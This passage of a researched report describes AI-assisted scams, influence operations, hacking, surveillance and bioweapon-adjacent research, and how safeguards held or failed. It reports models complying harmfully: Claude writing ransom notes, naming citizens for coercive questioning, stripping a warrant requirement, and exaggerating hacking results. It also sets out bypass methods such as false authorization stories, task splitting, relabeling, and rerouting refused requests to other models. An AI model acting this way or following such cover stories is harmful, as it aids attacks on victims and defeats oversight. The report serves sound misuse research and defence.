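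An organized fraud ring can spread the effort of setting up a downloaded model over thousands of calls, so even an excellent consent check might delay it by only a few days. Tools without safeguards can also weaken the safeguards on other tools. According to NBC Miami, Descript's consent statement was hard to fake except with a voice clone from another service, so its strength depended partly on what other companies and open-weight developers made available.

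The strongest argument for a consent check on a hosted cloning product is that it can stop people who act on impulse or lack the skill to find an alternative. Watermarks could also help trace the source of cloned voices in scam calls. If all the large services marked their audio reliably, an unmarked clone would suggest that the scammer had used a downloaded model or a careless company. At present, so little is known about which services mark their audio that a missing watermark is almost no help in identifying the source.

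## Covert persuasion on social media

Like cloned voices, fake social media accounts deceive people about who is speaking, often to spread a political message while hiding who is behind it. Researchers and companies call such campaigns influence operations. They used to need a staff of writers, but a chatbot can now do most of the writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about what their models wrote for these campaigns and what they refused. There is much less evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind.

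### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Members post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the design. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. "Community-aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained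 on comments that had won deltas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote the other two kinds. For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts and an AI judge chose the best. A researcher checked the chosen draft for harmful content before an account posted it.

Personalized replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. With roughly 160 posts in each group, the gap between 18% and 17% could easily be due to chance, so profiling people seems to have added little.

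The comparison with humans is weaker because the researchers randomized only among the three kinds of AI reply. The software chose which posts to answer and submitted the best of 16 drafts, while the human rate includes hasty comments from anyone. The researchers still got similar results after adjusting for how quickly a reply appeared.

They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posts had since been deleted. If none of those had produced a delta, the average for the AI replies would fall from about 15% to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, or one delta for every 13 comments, though some of those comments may have been second replies in the same discussion.

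A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion, because it takes almost no effort to give and doesn't show that the new opinion lasted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers didn't control for other bots on the forum, so some of the users they persuaded may have been bots.

The accounts also lied about who they were, posing as people including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. In 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. In 46%, it referred to someone else's identity, but that count includes passing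 mentions of groups such as teenagers, so it overstates how often the accounts targeted individuals.

The experiment therefore measured how persuasive AI comments are when they can include invented personal testimony. An AI account that told the truth about itself might have been less persuasive, and a human who invented a personal tragedy might have been more persuasive than the average commenter.

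### A false assurance of consent

The researchers told the profiling model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy because the Reddit users had agreed to take part, though none of them had. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions, and Alpert and Adams consider the assurance an attempt to get around the models' safety restrictions. The profiling went ahead, but nobody has reported what the model did without it, so the assurance may have been unnecessary. Advertisers routinely guess people's age and location, and a model might have done the same for anyone who asked.

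The Reuters reporters had also claimed to be doing research, and some of their claims were false. The Zurich users really were university researchers, and they reported having approval from an ethics committee. An identity check would have confirmed who they were without revealing that the consent was invented. With trusted access, the company would have discovered this only if it had also asked how they obtained consent and checked the answer.

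The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and the moderators told members about it in April. Reddit banned the accounts. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts itself, although the order of events is unclear. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

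A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The committee has since planned stricter reviews. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was considering whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers over the profiling.

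### What ChatGPT refused in three Chinese operations

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI reports that the plan included fake accounts complaining about the cost of living, emails to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi was on the far right. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

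The refusal held, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and locally run open-weight models, so the operators had other ways to do the work. When the user returned, a hashtag in the status report led OpenAI's investigators to posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it might never have learned that the campaign took place.

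OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of banned accounts. The operators of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images claiming that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They posted the comments and images on X with links to real news stories. ChatGPT also helped them automate their work across several social networks, but it refused to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li".

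The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used ChatGPT to generate comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. The operators asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments.

This group also used ChatGPT to generate batches of Chinese-language comments that repeated antisemitic tropes and harassed dissidents. ChatGPT had refused to insult Li, but it didn't refuse every attack on a dissident. OpenAI doesn't quote the comments or explain why ChatGPT wrote them. They may have been milder than the insults it refused to write, or the operators may have disguised what they wanted.

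OpenAI depends on new data centers, so it benefits if the first campaign makes opposition to them look foreign. It does acknowledge that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had, and that it found no sign the campaign had shifted public opinion.

### Influence operations that used Claude

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Their operators included state media staff, advertising and technology firms, and a lone Bangladeshi who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for rural voters. Some of the clearest refusals in the two companies' disclosures, and what the same users got anyway, were:

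| Operation | Refused | Written or built anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi (ChatGPT) | Advice on the plan | Edits to status reports on such campaigns |
| Data Center Bandwagon (ChatGPT) | Insults aimed at Li Ying | Posts by invented Americans |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic (Claude) | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Scripts with pro-Russian talking points, staff contracts requiring political loyalty |
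| Election platform in Malaysia (Claude) | Some requests, including after Claude recognized a dossier as political defamation | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts |

Most of these refusals protected a specific person the text would have harmed. Requests that only concealed who was speaking seem to have met much less resistance. In Kenya, for example, someone asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political posts made to look like spontaneous public comment instead of a coordinated campaign, and Anthropic reports no refusal.

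The pattern has exceptions. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then pose as him in live political conversations with his contacts. The activist and his contacts were identifiable victims, yet Anthropic mentions no refusal in this case either. The companies also don't list every refusal, so the pattern could be different.

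As with the phishing emails, several users got past Claude's objections by changing the request. In the Central African Republic case, Claude pointed out that a system for scoring the radio station's staff took their politics into account. The user relabeled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. After Claude refused to name people as militants, the same user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

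### Lawful text and hidden senders

A complaint about electricity prices is lawful and may be true. An American who posts one is taking part in politics, but a contractor in China who posts the same words under 20 invented names is deceiving people. A classifier that processes only the text can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in who posts the message and how many accounts that person controls.

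Even the request may look ordinary. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, and an honest campaign might also ask for 50 natural-sounding posts for its volunteers to adapt. A rule that a model should refuse whenever a user asks it to hide coordination would have applied in Kenya, but the operator could have left that instruction out. A broader ban on writing as someone else would affect novelists and speechwriters.

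Targeting is also a normal part of politics, and campaigns write different leaflets for pensioners and students. It becomes more troubling when the sender has secretly profiled the reader, as in Zurich, or tells each audience something different. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and had Claude rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Each article could have passed for ordinary partisan journalism on its own.

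Account enforcement is better suited to this than refusal training, because the agency's opposing articles all came from one Claude account. Social media companies have different evidence, such as when accounts were created and whether they post the same links. Anthropic says it can often detect an operation while someone is building it but can no longer see it after the content is posted. Tips between companies helped here, as they had against the Poipet scams. A lead from Meta started one of OpenAI's investigations, and a tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to its service led Anthropic to the Kenyan case.

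### A test of whether models will argue for harm

The operators in these cases mostly wanted political posts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would also try to talk people into things that almost everyone considers wrong. They instructed each model to persuade a user of a statement, had a second model play the skeptical user, and used a third to judge whether the first had tried to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and, in the most extreme category, calls for murder, torture and human trafficking.

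GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of the 100 most extreme cases, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in around 30% of the extreme cases, while OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always declined. Most of the models readily argued for conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that safeguards against persuasion are weaker than safeguards against direct help. The result for GPT-4o fits that, but the harmful goal came from the developer's standing instructions in the persuasion test and from the user in the direct-help test. Models may give more weight to a developer's instructions, as Claude seemed to in the dating apps, so some of the gap could reflect who made the request. Testing both requests in the same place would show how much.

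The judge model was reasonably reliable. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 77% of the time on the extreme topics, and replacing it with four other models gave rates between 56% and 65% on a fresh set of conversations. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and it then tried to persuade in at least 93% of cases on every extreme topic.

All of these models are now old. Squire's furniture scam is a later, related test, but a seller who asks for a delivery fee is very different from a recruiter for a terrorist group, so a model's behavior in one case is weak evidence of how it would behave in the other. Kowal and colleagues also measured only attempts to persuade, so an argument for torture counts the same whether or not it convinces anyone.

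### Whether the posts reached and moved anyone

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who study the cost of persuading voters with chatbots, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most of the influence operations seem to have failed at the first step.

The videos that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had no more than four views each, and the most-viewed image on Pixiv had 108. According to one of the operators' own reports, which the user gave ChatGPT, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI put both June 2026 campaigns in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content has spread.

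These figures may understate what such operations can do. According to the user, social networks had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days, so other companies' safeguards caused some of the failure. The operations that AI companies find may also be clumsier than the ones they miss.

Some operations did reach an audience, generally through a channel that already had one. OpenAI reported on a batch of AI-written tweets from a Russian content network. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI also found articles on mainstream African news sites by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist. Anthropic likewise saw the widest reach where state media distributed the content, including by radio and television.

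Views still don't show that anyone accepted the message. The best evidence on whether people do comes from experiments. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) summarizes two large studies in which chatbots changed people's opinions on candidates and policies, often by more than television advertisements do. The chatbots persuaded people more by presenting many factual claims, some of them made up, than by tailoring arguments to the person. That is consistent with the small difference between personalized and generic replies in Zurich. But the volunteers in the two large studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while most people scroll past a stranger's political post.

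The Zurich accounts didn't have to find an audience, because every reply went to someone who had asked for counterarguments. Their success shows what AI comments might do once they have a reader's attention. Operators who post from new accounts with no followers rarely get that attention, and better writing alone won't change that. Direct conversation might, as when Claude posed as the Iranian activist to people who already trusted him. Anthropic doesn't report whether those conversations changed anyone's views.

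### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires that a risk be measurable, among other conditions. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

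Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detected political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for groups such as children or people under authoritarian governments.

The influence operations offer some support for OpenAI's decision. Most reached few people, and investigators found them through patterns of use that no test before release could have revealed. The experiments count against it, since they suggest that the main obstacle is getting people's attention, which a popular chatbot already has. A company that relies on investigations also finds misuse only after it has begun.

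However, keeping persuasion on the list might not have made models more likely to refuse. OpenAI's tests had mainly measured how persuasive a model was, for instance by comparing its arguments with human replies from r/ChangeMyView. OpenAI released GPT-4o while the framework still covered persuasion, and Kowal and colleagues later found that the model would argue for murder and torture. To catch that before release, OpenAI would also have needed to test what the model would argue for.

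## Hacking, surveillance and weapons projects that used Claude

Most of the influence operations reached hardly anyone, but hackers don't need an audience, so a model's help can lead to damage much more directly. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude to break into companies, track dissidents and write guidance software for rockets. Several of these people got past its safeguards in much the same ways as the phishing testers had, though generally with more effort.

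### Two hacking campaigns with the same cover story

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on the user's computer, to steal data from organizations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic reported that the attacks may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

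The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that claimed the work was authorized security testing. Companies do hire people to break into their systems and report weaknesses, so many of the early requests could have been honest. But a tester has no reason to write a ransom note to a client, and Claude wrote the notes even though the requests for them contradicted the cover story. This was a clearer failure than translating a scammer's love letters. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity.

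Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation. The company detected it in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

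These hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies. Anthropic had identified the extortion campaign in June, so it had known about this cover story for around three months, but Claude still accepted it. The new classifier may not have been ready, or it may have missed an attack in which each task looked legitimate by itself.

Account enforcement worked better, though slowly. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them. By then the group had apparently passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, which a ban on Claude accounts could not undo. Claude's unreliability also slowed the group down. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. This obstacle, which was not a safeguard, will shrink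 as models improve.

### A year of banned accounts

Two campaigns this striking are weak evidence about ordinary misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking techniques.

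Most of the activity was preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of the users (67%) had Claude help with malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered (lateral movement).

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts they knew enough about to classify. If investigators got better at following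 serious attackers, the average score would rise even if the attackers stayed the same.

Technical skill made a fairly small difference. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), so it would account for about 8% of the variation. But the sample contains only people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled hackers are also the best at hiding, the study would underestimate how much skill matters.

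The study doesn't report how often Claude refused, so it can't provide a pass rate. It does show that account enforcement had to deal with many people whom the other safeguards hadn't stopped.

Anthropic has since added automatic blocks to its most capable models for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier work that defenders also do, it has a verification program, a form of trusted access. Such a program directly addresses the cover story used in both hacking campaigns, because a real security company can prove that it exists and show a contract, though a novelist who wants a phishing email for a book has no comparable proof to offer.

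### What Claude refused and what it helped build

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance and weapons projects as well as hacking. Six of them show how unevenly the safeguards worked:

| Case | Refused or blocked | Got through | Left after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian tool builder | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and fake login pages, built in pieces | Any finished tools |
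| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many surveillance tools | A working browser extension |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" | A weekly report, at first | Advice on controlling 10 named citizens, daily briefings | A manual on using AI for this work |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | No refusal reported | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The whole system |
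| Yemeni rocket group | Many requests | Some guidance software | An offline simulation toolkit |
| Russian procurement manager | No refusal reported | Supplier searches, misleading emails | Supplier contacts and any delivered goods |

Mali and Yemen are the only cases where Anthropic confirms what survived the ban. The other entries in the last column are probably right, because banning a user doesn't delete what they have already saved or bought.

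The Iranian tool builder used free accounts in 16 organizations, each with a single user, to develop spyware and web pages aimed at people in Iran. Some of the pages posed as tools for getting around censorship. The safeguards became less consistent when the user divided the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those requests, so the size of the change is unknown. The "nine out of ten" refusal rate is also uncertain. If it is based on just ten requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

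The two Iranian surveillance units were linked to domestic security agencies. One belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused when the units asked openly for profiles but helped with much of their software, including a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. In the influence operations, most refusals had involved text that would harm a specific person. Surveillance software may have no named target until somebody runs it, so a model that looks for a named victim could miss the danger.

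But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same organization had Claude do work that is hard to distinguish from the profiling Claude had refused. Claude analyzed 155,216 tweets, and the organization ended up with a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Claude's safeguards also failed to protect named people in China, where police and state security staff used Claude for what the government calls "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. Claude refused a police academy student's request for a weekly report, but after further prompting it produced advice that named 10 private citizens and assigned them to measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude had evidently recognized the harm before it complied, as GPT-5 had with the phishing emails.

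A local state security bureau met no such resistance. It told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, and over many sessions it got daily briefings on overseas dissidents. It also asked for details such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Safety training may not have covered this kind of routine official work, or the role may have made the requests seem legitimate. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not perform uniformly.

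The case in Mali shows how little a ban can do once the work is finished. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant, used it to do most of the engineering on a system that monitors calls and messages on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the user's request, Claude helped remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. A request to bypass courts is a strong warning sign, even in the middle of a long programming project. Anthropic banned the user, but the system runs on the agency's own computers with other models. A ban could stop the dating apps' personas, which needed Claude for every message, but only until the studio found another model or account.

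A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programs, one of which aimed for a range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid the purpose of the software and split the work over multiple sessions. It eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

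The group's return points to a weakness in account enforcement, because the group still had access after many blocked requests and a field test. Rockets fail for many reasons, so the failed launch isn't evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic has found no evidence that the group has put a working weapon into service.

In the Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude found suppliers in other countries and drafted emails that obscured who would receive the goods. Most of the manager's requests looked like ordinary purchasing, but Claude also helped write briefings to the manager's director that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. As in the scam compounds, the internal documents were more revealing than the messages to outsiders.

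### Task splitting in larger projects

Scammers seldom needed task splitting, because translating a message or designing a web page already looks harmless. Splitting matters more in hacking and weapons work, where a full description of the project would probably lead to a refusal. The Chinese espionage group, the Iranian tool builder and the Yemeni group all used it. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, sending each step to a new session doubled the pass rate. The real cases suggest that the method also works outside the laboratory, but none of them includes a count of attempts.

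Dividing a project into parts takes some expertise, because someone has to know what the parts are, put them together and find out why the result doesn't work. The Yemeni group already had engineering knowledge and hardware that a beginner would lack.

This obstacle is getting smaller, at least in hacking. The espionage group used software to divide the work, so it needed the expertise mainly to build that software. According to Anthropic, anyone can now download free programs for automated hacking that provide much of the same structure. This could help explain why skill made so little difference among the 832 accounts.

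Task splitting also produces more requests, which gives investigators more to connect. The user can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts, as the Iranian tool builder did. Honest programmers work in pieces too, so a company can't treat every divided project as suspicious. It needs some other sign, such as a series of web pages that imitate login screens, and evidence that the accounts belong to the same user. Free accounts are harder to link because there are no payment records to compare.

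### How these users differed from scammers

The Reuters reporters obtained phishing emails by pleading politely or claiming to be doing research. Claiming to be a security tester is the same kind of trick, but these users often supported the claim with weeks of work, specialized software and disguised connections.

Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Such a system can keep retrying long after a person would have given up. A different hacker, who targeted European political parties, worked for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity blended in with the customers' own.

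Long projects also leave more evidence, which gives Anthropic more chances to act against the accounts behind them. The espionage group made thousands of requests at its peak, and that volume helped Anthropic find it. Stopping a hacking campaign halfway can still protect the remaining targets, but a surveillance system may be ready to use before anyone investigates.

It isn't clear whether these projects met stronger safeguards than the scams did. Anthropic doesn't identify which safeguard blocked the Yemeni group's requests. It says it only recently launched classifiers for explosives and conventional weapons, so the group may have faced mostly refusal training and account enforcement, the same two layers scammers face. If so, the fraud cases were a fairly good guide to how those layers would fail, even though the possible harm was much greater.

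They are less useful for judging how much damage follows. A phishing email can be sent as soon as it is written, but guidance software is useless without a rocket, and the Yemeni group apparently had trouble combining the two. The Malian system was closer to ready for use because the state already had access to the phone networks.

### Why Anthropic reported almost no misuse of Fable or Mythos

None of these cases involved Fable or the Mythos models. From December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reported only one case of misuse of those models, the distillation case. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos to a small group of approved organizations with some of those safeguards removed.

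Part of the explanation is that Fable was available for only about 66 of the 274 days in the reporting period. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

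Anthropic's report has about 37 case studies outside distillation. Suppose these were spread evenly over the period, and one in ten of the users would have chosen Fable when it was available. Even if Fable's safeguards were no better than those of the other models, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the cases involved it. If half of the users would have chosen it, the chance would be about 1%. The true share is unknown, but some users couldn't have chosen Fable. The Iranian tool builder, for example, used free accounts, while Fable was available at launch through paid plans and developer access.

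Restricted access is a good explanation for Mythos. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted to use an unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal stole some access keys from an AI vendor but never reached the model. This is limited evidence because it involves only one attacker.

There is also direct evidence that Fable's safeguards made a difference. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up after the safeguards degraded the results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it considered them less protected. The attacker and the goal stayed the same while the safeguards changed, so this natural experiment is better evidence than the mere absence of cases. The safeguards also displaced the attempt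 to other models. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, so Zhipu could avoid the protection on Anthropic's newest model by using an older one.

Tests before the release support the same conclusion. Fable's classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In one outside test, Fable complied with none of the harmful hacking requests, even when testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Participants in a bug bounty program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

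The safeguards still had at least one serious gap. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the export controls, and that a new classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time. That is a good result against a known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

Stronger classifiers also can't explain why Anthropic reported no scams or influence operations on Fable, because the classifiers it announced at launch did not cover those areas. At least some of the difference must be due to Fable's short time on the market, its price, or cheaper models being good enough for tasks such as translating scam messages.

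The safeguards could also affect the count, because when Fable's classifiers detect a request in a covered area, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A hacker who selected Fable might therefore get help only from Opus, and Anthropic could record the case as misuse of Opus. The company doesn't explain how it counts such cases. If it counts them this way, Fable's record would look clean partly because Opus answered the suspicious requests.

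Some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic, including business traffic, for 30 days, which should make misuse easier to find than on models that some customers can use without any record. But it then deletes nearly all of the data, so a project spread over several months could be hard to reconstruct. The September report also came out only ten weeks after Fable's return, and some investigations may still have been under way.

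Zhipu's decision to switch models is the strongest evidence that the new safeguards deterred someone. To establish whether they deterred anyone else, Anthropic would need to publish how many people used each model, how many requests it blocked, and how many accounts it banned. Those figures would show whether hackers tried Fable and failed or hardly tried it.

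## Biological research and the safeguards built for it

Fable's classifiers covered biology as well as hacking, and when the model launched in June 2026 they blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic intended this because it judged that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere. Victims of a phishing email can lose their savings, but a single successful attack with a dangerous virus could kill a great many people, so AI companies have built protections for biology that they haven't built for fraud.

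### How a biological classifier differs from refusal training

Unlike refusal training, a biological classifier covers only one area of harm, and the company has to decide what falls within it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers learn from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining Fable.

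A classifier costs more to run because it has to check every exchange, while refusal training adds little to the running cost once the model is finished. Honest users bear the larger burden, although an equally strict classifier for fraud would affect far more of them. Blocked biology questions go to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, Anthropic at first made this switch without telling users and stopped doing so after many complained.

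Anthropic also blocked questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The alternative was to delay Fable for weeks or months while building more precise classifiers. On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the margin, and in its own tests about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Users can now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and school biology. The classifiers still block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says professional biologists therefore can't yet use Fable for research.

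Anthropic doesn't report how many questions the classifiers still block, or how many dangerous ones the new version misses. It says only that the new version still "generally" reacts to harmful and dual-use research. If the new version misses more dangerous questions than the old one did, some of the 85% came from weaker protection.

### Two cases in which the classifiers mostly held

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

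In the first case, a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request in May for help with a grant application. The application was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The combination of subject and institute led Anthropic to investigate further. OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet scams, by contrast, began with a tip from another company.

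The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developers knew that blocked requests annoyed these customers, so they had the platform send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. This is displacement without any effort by the user, who may not have known that Claude had refused. Anthropic doesn't name the other model or report how much it helped.

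Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology requests directly to more permissive models instead of to Claude. The developer had presented this change as a way to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it. The code presumably contained no dangerous biology, so a biological classifier was unlikely to block it. Claude also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms.

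The second case involved a researcher outside the United States who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't spread efficiently between people. Research on its adaptation could help scientists recognize a pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study plans.

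Anthropic concludes that its classifiers forced the researcher to use weaker models. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't mention any blocked attempts on stronger models, and the researcher may have preferred the weaker ones because they were cheaper. If the classifiers were the reason, the outcome was better than in the chikungunya case, because the researcher got less capable help and stayed on a service where Anthropic could eventually find and ban the account.

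### Resellers and rerouted requests

Resellers get access to a model through large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment cards, and sell it to people who can't or won't buy it directly. The dating-app studio had obtained most of its accounts this way. In Anthropic's third biological case, an account that appeared to have one user belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them was working on pox viruses. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user could easily have misread or missed that work.

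Bans do little lasting damage to a reseller with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some of its accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese AI companies, so one network can serve several organizations.

Requests can also reach Claude without the user's knowledge. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought Kimi was answering. People who use an intermediary, including researchers comparing refusals, therefore can't be sure whose safeguards they are dealing with.

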